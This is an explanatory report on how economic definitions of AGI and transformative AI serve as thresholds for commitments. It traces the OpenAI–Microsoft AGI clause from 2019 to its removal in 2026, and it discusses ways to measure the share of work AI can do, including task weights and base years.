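# Economic task measures as thresholds for commitments about transformative AI

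## What an economic threshold for AI is and what depends on it

An economic threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated level of performance at paid work that triggers a commitment once AI systems reach it. The commitment binds a company or government to do something or to stop doing something. For example, a developer might promise to share its profits once AI can do most of the work that people are now paid to do, or a government might promise to fund retraining.

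Such conditions are common in law. A bank can call in a loan when the borrower's debts pass a fixed multiple of earnings, and many pensions rise with the consumer price index. These conditions work because accountants and statistical offices already produce the numbers, using methods both sides accepted beforehand. Nobody produces an agreed number for the share of human work that AI can do. Anyone who wants to make such a promise about advanced AI therefore has to decide first what to measure, and it isn't obvious that any available measure is good enough to hold a reluctant party to the promise.

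### The Charter definition

The best-known wording is from the Charter that OpenAI, then a non-profit research organisation, published in April 2018. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes software that needs a person to operate it. "Outperform" means doing better than humans, though OpenAI did not specify which humans, or whether better means higher quality, greater speed or lower cost. "Most" presumably means more than half, but it is unclear whether that is half of jobs, hours or wages.

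People at OpenAI varied the wording of the definition early on. In June 2018, co-founder Greg Brockman gave two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives both the Charter sentence and a "working definition" that left out autonomy (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). The next year, Brockman and Sutskever wrote of "automated systems" in *The OpenAI Mission*. These differences hardly matter in conversation, but they might in a contract, because a system that beats professionals only while a supervisor checks on it every hour could pass under one wording and fail under another.

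Neither the Charter nor Brockman's testimony to Congress gives an outright reason for defining AGI by work, even though the term has "intelligence" in its name. Brockman's testimony stressed impact. His examples of the work in question were starting companies, making business deals and writing books, and he located the core danger of AGI in the speed of the change it could cause. His first policy recommendation was measurement, and he told VentureBeat (2018) that week that better ways to measure the technology were the most important thing for governments to develop. He also conceded in the testimony that AGI was "more of an arbitrary marker" for a world that AI has transformed. The most likely reading is that the founders cared about the point at which AI transforms society, and chose work because that change would show up in work. Brockman and Sutskever's 2019 comparison of AGI to a "hyper-effective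 company" rather than a mind fits this reading.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), which compares rival AGI definitions, defends the choice on similar grounds, arguing that a definition based on work ties an abstract debate to a social consequence that people can measure and already care about. The paper also gives the main objection, that economic value is not a property of minds. A machine can displace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's thinking, and it can match human thinking in areas where no labour market exists. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) adds the moral complaint that the Charter wording treats other kinds of work as less valuable. For example, the wording counts care for a parent when an agency provides it but not when the parent's own child does.

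How serious these objections are depends on the promise. A measure of paid work suits a clause about profits or wages, even if it is a poor guide to cognition. The first objection is more serious for a clause about safety, because a system could become dangerous through a skill that almost nobody is paid to use.

The alternative is to measure the abilities themselves. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, does this with a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. OpenAI also uses an ability-based definition in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. A system might meet an ability-based definition but not an economic one if, for example, it reasoned better than nearly everyone but couldn't hold down a job for a month without someone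 correcting its mistakes.

### Transformative AI

A second term, transformative AI, partly overlaps in meaning with AGI. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described it in 2016 as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This description is based on AI's effect on the world, whereas the Charter defines AGI by what a system can do.

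General intelligence and economic transformation could each arrive without the other. Regulators might keep a system that outperforms most workers off the market for years, leaving the economy much as it was. Or a few narrow systems, good at little besides drug design and energy technology, might change living standards as much as the steam engine did, without any system being generally intelligent.

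A promise triggered by transformative AI is hard to apply because it is unclear exactly what counts as transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions of the term and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Even a definition that requires change "comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves unclear what that change would consist of. Such a change is also easiest to recognise when it is well under way, and by then a promise to prepare people for it would be late.

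Some definitions of AGI measure economic results, as definitions of transformative AI do. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, lists versions that require $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10%. Conversely, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term transformative AI but would measure it with an "Economic Turing Test", which is based on paid work.

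### The four parts of a threshold

Any threshold that can bind someone has four parts. In a flood warning, for example, the quantity is the river's height at a certain bridge, the level is five metres, the judge is the agency that reads the gauge, and the consequence is that the town evacuates. If one part is missing, the warning fails. People argue about which bridge to use or how high is too high, or they agree that the river has flooded but don't evacuate.

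The Charter definition supplies a quantity of sorts (the economically valuable work at which AI outperforms people) and a level ("most"). OpenAI added the other two parts elsewhere. Fortune (2024) reported that the company gave its non-profit board the job of deciding when its systems had met the definition, and that this decision would have cut off its biggest partner, Microsoft. OpenAI was therefore both the author of the condition and its judge. Aguilera Briones, who treats authorship, certification and the power to revise as things to check in any definition, notes that the authority to revise this one was internal to OpenAI and undisclosed. An author's stake in the verdict doesn't make a criterion false, but it gives the other party to an agreement good reason to want someone else to decide whether the criterion has been met.

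Events in 2026 showed what happens to the term AGI when these parts are missing. In an April interview, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that the company had a formal definition, but that everyone has their own intuitions and that in his view "we're about 80% of the way there" (*OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, 2026). When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he told reporters, "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger attached and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Because the announcement had no consequence attached, it committed OpenAI to nothing, and nobody needed a judge to check it.

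OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been moving in the same direction for some time. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes him in 2024 doubting that AGI is a moment in time and predicting that two people would probably not agree even on the year it arrived. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles from Altman that give AGI less prominence than the Charter did. Altman may well be right that the change is gradual, but a contract still needs a date. The level of the threshold and the choice of judge matter so much because together they determine that date.

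As for the consequence, the commitments that could hang on an economic threshold fall into roughly four kinds.

- Rights under a contract: a partner's licence to use a developer's models ends or changes when AI reaches the level.
- Sharing of profits: a developer hands over part of its returns above some point, in the spirit of Brockman's remark to Congress that if AGI creates the value of "100 Microsofts or more", a small group should not keep it all.
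- Safety measures: a developer tightens security, submits to outside testing, pauses, or gives way to a rival.
- Public support for workers: a government starts retraining schemes, wage insurance or cash payments when AI takes over a given share of work.

OpenAI's Charter includes a safety commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI first. It suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. This condition is hard to judge because it requires deciding what would count as AGI and estimating the probability that someone else will build it.

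### Jobs as bundles of tasks

"Most economically valuable work" is too broad to measure directly, so researchers first divide it into smaller units. Labour economists typically treat a job as a bundle of tasks and expect technology to take over tasks before whole jobs. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) applies this idea to AI, arguing that automation affects tasks rather than entire jobs and that demand shifts towards the parts of jobs that need judgement and oversight.

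A credit analyst at a bank is a fair example. The first task below comes from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, via *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025). The others are typical of the job.

1. Analyse credit data and financial statements to judge the risk of a loan.
2. Calculate financial ratios and compare the applicant with similar firms.
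3. Write a report that sets out the risk and recommends terms.
4. Talk to the applicant to clear up gaps in the accounts.
5. Present the case to the loan committee and answer its questions.
6. Watch existing borrowers for signs of trouble and decide when to step in.

Spreadsheets automated most of the arithmetic in the second task long ago, but banks kept employing credit analysts, who spent the time saved on the other tasks. A language model can also draft the report in the third task and do much of the reading in the first. The conversation with a nervous applicant and the session with the committee are harder to automate, partly because the bank may want a person there who can take the blame.

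If a job is treated as a list of tasks, a threshold can be defined as the share of all tasks in the economy, suitably weighted, that AI can do. Someone could try to measure that share, but the measure assumes that a job contains nothing beyond its listed tasks. Much of a good analyst's work is noticing that the figures in one task contradict what the applicant claimed in another, which no task on the list covers.

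### Help, ability, use and replacement

People use "AI can do this task" to mean four different things. The third task on the analyst's list, writing the report, shows the difference.

| State of affairs | At the bank | What measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Help: AI makes a person faster at the task | The analyst finishes the report in half the time | Exposure indices, which rate whether AI could substantially speed up each task on a list |
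| Ability: AI does the task alone | AI writes a report as good as the analyst's, with nobody correcting it | Tests that set AI's work against that of professionals |
| Use: firms have AI work on the task | The bank's reports now come out of an AI tool | AI companies' usage records and surveys of firms |
| Replacement: AI takes the place of workers | The bank employs fewer analysts than it otherwise would | Employment and wage statistics |

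There is a range of cases between AI helping with a task and AI being able to do it. Shao and colleagues asked AI experts to place tasks on a five-level scale of human involvement. At the first level, an AI agent handles the task entirely on its own. At the middle level, the agent and a person work as equal partners, and at the last, the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. Only the first level clearly meets the Charter's requirement of high autonomy.

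Readers can easily misread published figures if they lose track of which state each one describes. Shao and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of around 80% of US workers, and over half the tasks of 19%. They also cite usage data from early 2025, in which at least some workers in 36% of occupations were already using AI for a quarter or more of their tasks. These figures cover AI's possible effects and its actual use, but they don't measure how many tasks AI could finish unaided or how many jobs had been lost.

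The four don't follow one another in a fixed order. AI that only helps workers can still shrink a workforce. Suppose a bank's ten analysts spend half their time on work that AI lets them do twice as fast. Each saves a quarter of the week, so the bank could process the same number of loans with seven and a half analysts. Or it could keep all ten and review a third more applications, in which case AI use has spread without replacing anyone. AI may also be able to do a task for years without being used for it, because the law requires a human signature or customers won't accept a machine. METR says that whether AGI depresses wages or causes mass unemployment depends on adoption rates and regulatory barriers as well as on how fast capabilities advance.

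On its face, the Charter definition concerns ability, since a system can outperform accountants before any firm has thought of replacing them. Aguilera Briones reads definitions of this kind more strictly, holding that no one can tell whether they are met until there is evidence of broad labour substitution. That reading goes further than OpenAI's wording, but it shows that two careful readers can judge the same definition by different evidence, one by test results and the other by employment figures. They might declare the threshold met years apart.

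## The contracts that used the definition and what became of them

OpenAI and Microsoft wrote the Charter's definition of AGI into a contract in 2019, and part of what Microsoft received from OpenAI depended on it for almost seven years. The companies revised the condition twice and then dropped it.

| Agreement | Condition | Who decided | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
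| 2023 | Systems could generate about $100 billion in total profits | OpenAI, by press accounts | The same rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and outside experts confirm it | An independent panel | Exclusivity, access to research methods and a share of revenue |
| April 2026 | None (payments and licence run to fixed dates) | No one | Nothing that depends on AGI |

### The 2019 contract

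The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, the court battle between Elon Musk and Sam Altman over OpenAI's future. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter's wording with "systems" changed to "a system", a change that could have mattered. If OpenAI had built one system that outperformed accountants, another that outperformed radiologists, and others that together covered most economically valuable work, it would have met the Charter's definition but arguably not the contract's, which seems to require a single system that outperforms humans at most of that work.

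The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collected the wording that OpenAI published over the years. In July 2019 the company wrote that it needed a lot of money for computing power and would raise it by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. This fitted the Charter, because OpenAI could hardly promise that AGI would benefit all of humanity after selling the rights to one company.

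Press coverage at the time described the goal in terms of ability. Fortune (2019) explained AGI as an attempt to get computers to learn new skills and complete varied tasks as humans can. A reader would not have guessed from this that the contract depended on the value of work.

OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, as Fortune (2025) later reported. The definition names no test, data source or date, so OpenAI could have based a declaration on benchmark scores, sales or an impressive demonstration. Microsoft could have objected to any of these, arguing for example that the system still needed supervision, or that "most" work meant most wages rather than most tasks. But neither company could have pointed to an accepted figure, and the outcome of a lawsuit would have depended on how a judge interpreted the dozen-word definition.

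### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete standard for AGI in 2023. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would not count as having reached AGI until its systems had "the ability to generate" all the profit that Microsoft and the other early investors could ever claim. Documents OpenAI gave to investors put those profits at about $100 billion. This standard became known as "sufficient AGI". Neither company published the 2023 agreement, so outsiders know its terms only from press reports.

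The $100 billion was the most that OpenAI's early investors could receive under a cap on their returns, not an estimate of how much work AI can do. In effect, Microsoft would keep its licence until OpenAI had systems good enough for it to pay those investors in full. The columnist Matt Levine had imagined such an ending in 2023, in a passage that Willison also quotes, where OpenAI builds a superintelligence, sends its investors a cheque for their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to benefiting humanity.

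This test is quite sensible as a condition for ending an investor's rights, but it works less well as a definition of AGI. Apple and Alphabet have each made around $100 billion in a year without outperforming humans at most work, and a system that did outperform humans at most work might earn little if rivals offered the same thing cheaply.

The reported wording of the test requires only that OpenAI's systems have the ability to generate $100 billion, though people often summarise it as a requirement that OpenAI earn that much. The two conditions would be judged very differently. Profits already earned appear in audited accounts, so even if Microsoft had disputed how the accountants treated research spending, both sides would have been arguing about the same books. But waiting for the profits causes delay, because they come in well after the systems that earn them.

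Judging a system's ability to earn profits requires a forecast, which depends on assumptions about prices, costs and customers. Suppose OpenAI had a system that could do the work of five million office staff. If customers paid $10,000 a year for each worker's worth of output, and the computing for it cost $6,000, OpenAI would make $20 billion a year and reach $100 billion in five years. If a rival released an equally good system and the price fell to $7,000, OpenAI would make only $5 billion a year and need twenty years, even though its own system was just as capable as before.

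In a dispute, OpenAI could have presented the first forecast and Microsoft the second. Whoever decided it would have had to predict competition in the AI industry, which has little to do with whether a machine outperforms people at work such as accounting. A company could pass such a test while losing money if its forecast was persuasive enough.

It is unclear how much the profit figure restrained OpenAI in practice. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI until October 2025, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by then. If the reported 2023 terms still applied, Microsoft's worry makes most sense on the reading that a forecast of $100 billion in profit was enough, because OpenAI could not have made an early declaration if it had to earn the money first.

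### The expert panel of October 2025

The two companies renegotiated when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would hold roughly 27% of the new company, a stake worth about $135 billion. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. As TechRadar pointed out, this meant OpenAI could no longer settle the matter alone.

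The announcement attached different rights to different events:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive right of its cloud service Azure to offer OpenAI's models to developers, lasted "until Artificial General Intelligence".
- If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to build AGI itself, limits on computing power applied until OpenAI declared AGI.
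- OpenAI's revenue-share payments, and Microsoft's access to its confidential research methods, lasted until the panel verified AGI. The access to research would end after 2030 in any case.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI.

Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had taken until December to agree. The limits on Microsoft's own AGI work would have lifted in March, and the revenue share would have continued until December. It is hard to tell from the phrase "until Artificial General Intelligence" whether Microsoft would have kept its exclusive rights during those nine months. The published summary doesn't settle the point, though the signed contract may well do so.

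The amounts involved were still large. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If revenue were $50 billion a year, for example, a verdict one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion, so each company had an interest in the date. But the last item on the list had lowered the stakes in another way, by letting Microsoft keep its rights to models and products even after AGI. Microsoft had stood to lose those rights under the original contract.

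The panel addressed one weakness of the earlier arrangement, in which OpenAI both wrote the condition and decided whether it had been met. But OpenAI named no members and didn't explain who would choose them, what evidence they would examine, how long they could take, or whether either side could appeal. It also didn't describe any way for Microsoft or the panel to start a review if OpenAI didn't say the condition had been met.

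Many commercial contracts send disputes to an independent expert. When a company changes hands, for example, an accountant often settles disagreements over the final price. This works because both sides accepted existing accounting standards before the dispute. A panel on AGI would have had no such standard to apply unless the contract supplied one. The press was also unsure of the definition. Fortune gave it as the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human". That version leaves out physical work and requires AI only to match humans, so a panel using it could have verified AGI much sooner than one using the 2019 wording.

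### From "unchanged" to fixed dates

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026), published the same day, said that OpenAI's earlier terms with Microsoft still held, including the contract's definition of AGI and the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it.

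This confirms that the contract still contained a definition in early 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft assured investors and customers that the definition had not changed, but they did not quote it. It may have been the sentence from 2019, the profit test from 2023 or newer wording from October 2025.

The terms that OpenAI published two months later, on 27 April, removed the condition. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032 but lose exclusivity, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would also stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, the change that Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share in a fresh step* (2026) led with.

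OpenAI did not explicitly announce that it had removed the AGI clause. Willison inferred it from the phrase about technology progress, and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the phrase the same way. Brockman's remark in September that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger leaves little doubt that they were right.

OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by declaring AGI, and in return got a limit on the total and the freedom to work with Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in return for payments that no declaration could cut short. These terms don't require anyone to judge what AI can do. The two companies can still disagree about what counts as revenue, but auditors routinely settle such questions.

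There is no sign that OpenAI ever made a formal declaration or that the panel ever had a case to consider, so the record doesn't support the conclusion that the companies tried to measure AGI, failed and gave up. The immediate reason for the April talks seems to have been the cloud business. According to 张's article *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the Financial Times had reported that Microsoft considered legal action over the Amazon partnership. Directions on Microsoft also says that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but did not sue.

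The parties started with an economic definition, added a profit figure, then a panel, and finally relied on dates. Neither company ever published, as evidence under the contract, a measurement of how much economically valuable work AI could do. The definition remained in force for years without anyone having to apply it, so we can't learn from its history whether a better-specified version would have worked.

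### Amazon's $35 billion

For a few months in 2026, it seemed that Amazon might also have tied a payment to AGI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report from The Information on 25 February. Under terms still being negotiated, Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an IPO.

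The companies signed two days later. Amazon disclosed in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, that it had to buy the remaining shares once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever happened first. The filing does not mention AGI. The attached contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), uses the term "Mandatory Funding Event" for the first trigger, but Amazon replaced the definition with asterisks. According to a note at the top, the omitted passages are "not material" and of a kind that Amazon treats as confidential.

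The definition is unpublished, but the procedure around it is public and far more precise than anything OpenAI and Microsoft published about their panel. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the defined event, and Amazon then had five business days to buy all the remaining shares. Either company could ask a Delaware court to enforce the agreement, and the obligation would lapse at the end of 2028. This precision suggests that the lawyers expected someone to rely on the threshold, but outsiders can't tell what evidence the court would have considered without seeing the definition.

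Whether the milestone was AGI remains open. On the day of the announcement, Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this to mean that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. That may be right, but his words better fit the Microsoft licence, which would have ended at AGI, than a payment triggered by AGI. When it announced the partnership, OpenAI (2026) said it expected the $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met", so the companies evidently didn't think the conditions were far off.

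Amazon reported in a 31 July filing that it had completed the investment, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Lee (2026), in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*, puts the resulting stake at about 5%. OpenAI had not gone public, and Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) notes that Amazon did not name a milestone that had triggered the payment.

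The best available explanation is that Amazon chose to pay. According to the Financial Times, as relayed by 张, OpenAI had met neither condition, and Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after the April agreement with Microsoft allowed Amazon's cloud business to serve OpenAI. The contract let Amazon buy any or all of the shares early "in its sole discretion". The timing also supports this explanation, because Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after the end of June, whereas a Mandatory Funding Event would have obliged it to buy everything at once. Apparently, nobody had to decide whether OpenAI had reached the contract's milestone for Amazon to pay the $35 billion.

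### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the April agreement. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Brockman ended the press briefing with the words quoted in its title. He had been more careful earlier in the briefing, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel" that its era had begun, according to the account Siegler quotes.

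Reporters differed on whether his remark was a claim about the labour market or about intelligence. Franzen explained AGI with the Charter's sentence about economically valuable work, while Constantin told readers that OpenAI defines it as systems generally smarter than humans.

The evidence was test results. On part of OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well AI operates computer software, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. These are large gains, and the OSWorld tasks resemble a good deal of office work. But to conclude from the OSWorld score that Astra met the threshold of "most economically valuable work", someone would need to know what share of all paid work such tasks represent,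 which the benchmark doesn't measure.

Brockman's announcement in September 2026 affected no payment or licence. Under the contract terms in force before October 2025, a formal version of it from OpenAI could have put Microsoft's licence in doubt, and Microsoft would have had good reason to challenge it in court, perhaps over a profit forecast. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have sent the test results to a panel of experts, whose decision would have affected billions of dollars in revenue share.

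Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it as one. He also thought the company was partly to blame for how loaded the term had become, one reason being that it had once written AGI into its contract with Microsoft.

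## Turning "most economically valuable work" into a quantity

OpenAI and Microsoft never had to work out how much economically valuable work AI could do. Doing so would require choosing between several readings of almost every word in the Charter's definition. Survey designers have done the most to define these words, because forecasters can't predict the date of an event that nobody has described. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) based its question on the O\*NET task database. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) asked about every task that human workers do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) set limits on skill and cost.

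| Definition | Standard AI must reach | How much work | Which work | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | Better than "humans" | "Most" | Economically valuable work | None stated |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 survey | Better than the median person paid to do the task in 2019 | Over 90% of tasks | Tasks in O\*NET | None stated |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Better than human workers | Every task | All, except where being human is itself an advantage | Cheaper than workers |
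| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 survey | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 | At least 90% of tasks in every occupation covered | Non-physical work | Five times the cost of human labour |
| METR | Expert level | "The vast majority" | Non-physical work | None stated |

### The choices in each word

Measuring whether AI is "highly autonomous" requires a limit on human help. A limit of zero would be stricter than what most employees face. A partner, for example, reads a junior lawyer's contract before the client sees it. A fairer rule might allow AI as much checking as an employer gives a person in the same job, and count anything beyond that as human work. If a manager spends half an hour checking an analyst's credit report but two hours checking the AI's version, the extra hour and a half would count as work that AI hasn't taken over. The length of the assignment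 also matters, because a system that needs no help for an hour may need a lot of it over three months. METR deals with this by including "complex, months-long projects" in its definition.

Whether an AI system "outperforms" humans depends on which humans it is compared with. *Pathways to AGI* points out that AI companies' definitions could refer to the best human at a task, a randomly selected one, or an average across all humanity. Most adults can't prepare a company's accounts, so a system could beat the average person at accountancy and still be useless to a client. That is a good reason to compare AI with people who do the task for a living, as the surveys do. Even then, a system that beats the median accountant may be much less capable than one that beats 90% of accountants.

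The Charter also has no cost limit, so on a literal reading a system could qualify even if running it cost a hundred times an analyst's salary. If an analyst's report costs a bank $400, AI would have to write it for less than $400 to meet Grace and colleagues' definition, but the Forecasting Research Institute's would allow a cost of up to $2,000. Few banks would pay $2,000 for a slightly better report. The looser limit would therefore give an earlier warning, while the stricter one is closer to the point where firms have a reason to replace people.

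Many definitions of this kind replace "most" with a threshold of 90% or more. Ben Mann uses a lower threshold with his "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is AI. According to *Pathways to AGI*, Mann would say transformative AI had arrived once AI could pass this test for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's 90% threshold applies to every occupation separately, which makes it harder to reach than it looks. AI that could do 99% of the tasks in every desk job except one, and 85% in that one, would not meet it.

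"Work" could include physical work or leave it out. The Charter doesn't exclude plumbing or nursing, so AI might have to control capable robots to meet the threshold. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute count only non-physical work, so AI could meet the threshold many years earlier if robots lag behind software.

Unpaid work, such as caring for one's own child, is harder to include because it has no wage. Including it means assigning it a price, such as what a nanny would charge for the same hours. Leaving it out is simpler, but the total then rises whenever parents hire nannies for care they used to provide themselves.

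### The task share

These choices turn the definition into a fraction. In words, the task share is the total weight of the tasks on which AI meets the standard, divided by the total weight of all tasks. In symbols:

S = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ

- S is the task share, between 0 and 1.
- i is the number of a task on the list, so that i = 1 is the first task, i = 2 the second, and so on.
- wᵢ is the weight of task i, such as the hours people spend on it or the wages they earn for it.
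- aᵢ is 1 if AI meets the standard on task i and 0 if it doesn't.
- Σ means "add up over every task on the list".

AI crosses the threshold when S passes a stated level, such as 0.5 or 0.9. In the Charter, "work" determines the list of tasks, "economically valuable" determines the weights, "highly autonomous" and "outperform" determine the standard for each aᵢ, and "most" determines the level.

Suppose the credit analyst from the bank works 40 hours a week: 12 on reading financial statements, 2 on ratios, 8 on reports, 5 on talking to applicants, 3 on the loan committee and 10 on watching existing borrowers. If AI beats the best analysts only at ratios and reports, S is 10/40, or 25%. If it also beats the median analyst at reading statements, S by that lower standard is 22/40, or 55%. The same system therefore does "most" of the work when compared with the median analyst but not when compared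 with the best, and different weights would change the result again.

The choice between tasks and whole jobs can matter even more. Suppose every job in an economy consists of ten equally important tasks, and AI can do nine of them in each job. AI can then do 90% of tasks but no job from start to finish, so a clause that requires AI to do "most tasks" would have taken effect, while one that requires "most jobs" would not.

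### When the economy moves

The weights can change before AI reaches the threshold. If the weights are current wages, S falls as firms adopt machines, because it counts only work that machines could do but people still get paid for. For example, farm workers in an imaginary economy might earn $60 of every $100 paid in wages. Inventors then build machines that can do all the farm work, farms lay off nearly everyone, and the workers find other jobs. A generation later, farm workers earn $2 of every $100. The machines can still do all the farm work, but S has fallen from 60% to 2%. If the last farm worker left, farm tasks would have no wage bill and would drop out of both the numerator and the denominator.

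In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, the AI researcher Julian Togelius (2024) rejects the definition because work loses much of its economic value, he argues, when machines outperform people at it. People then mostly leave that work and find new work, as they did when farming declined and they became management consultants and rheumatologists. Togelius thinks it "preposterous" to claim that any technology would be better than people at whatever work they invent in response to it. He adds that a language model sent to the distant past with a computer and a large battery would have little economic use because it couldn't milk cows or harvest wheat. He argues that the definition therefore depends on the time and culture, and concludes that AGI is a useless concept.

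The history is hard to dispute, but the prediction is weaker because it assumes that people will always learn new work faster than machines do. A threshing machine couldn't do bookkeeping, but a general AI system might learn a new occupation as quickly as the first people to enter it. Togelius's argument also requires the economy to adjust about as fast as AI improves. If AI became able to do most of today's work within two years, the task share would pass one half before many workers had moved, even with current weights. If automation were slow, the condition might never hold.

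In an online forum debate about the same problem, one participant proposed that AI should count as doing most work only if it would still do more than half of it after the economy had adjusted, with AI earning more than half of national income. Another objected with a thought experiment in which someone in 1800 wants to know how important mechanised farm equipment will be, so they call 2025 and ask what share of the economy is devoted to it. The share is tiny, as it is for top hats, so the caller wrongly concludes that neither will matter much. The second participant preferred to measure value in the economy of the person asking, here the economy of 1800.

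That amounts to fixing the economy at a base year. In the formula, the weights stay as they were at the start and only AI's abilities change over time:

S(t) = Σ wᵢ(0)aᵢ(t) / Σ wᵢ(0)

Here 0 is the base year and t is the year of measurement. In the farming example, S stays at 60% no matter how many farm workers leave. Zhang and colleagues' definition uses 2019 as its base year. Aguilera Briones notes that forecasters commonly ask when AI will be able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025.

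The human standard also needs a base year. Accountants who use AI work faster than they did without it, so a comparison with current accountants would set a target that rises as AI improves. A clause that requires AI to be cheaper than human workers needs a base year for wages too. If competition from AI pushed analysts' pay below the price of the AI, the system would stop meeting the standard even though it was no less capable.

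The first participant's answer showed a drawback of this solution. Fifty years of ordinary software development might gradually automate half of today's tasks, and AI would then cross the threshold without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived. By then, most people might have jobs that aren't on the list. The two participants also considered a world where AI does desk work for almost nothing while manual work by humans remains valuable. The first participant thought people there wouldn't say "we have AGI", because AI couldn't do most of what they did all day.

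An expiry date would deal with the slow case, since a promise that lapses after fifteen years can't take effect after fifty. A base year also requires someone to record at the start what each task involved, how well and how fast people did it, and what they earned, because nobody in 2040 will be able to test the accountants of 2025.

### All tasks or all occupations

People can respond very differently to two similar definitions, as Grace and colleagues found when they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues in autumn 2023. They asked 1,714 respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 when all occupations would be "fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do them better and more cheaply than human workers. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption.

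| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 |

The median dates are 69 years apart, although the two events should happen at nearly the same time. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job made up of those tasks, so the distinction between tasks and jobs should almost disappear when the level is "all". The distinction matters a great deal when the level is "most", as in the economy of ten jobs.

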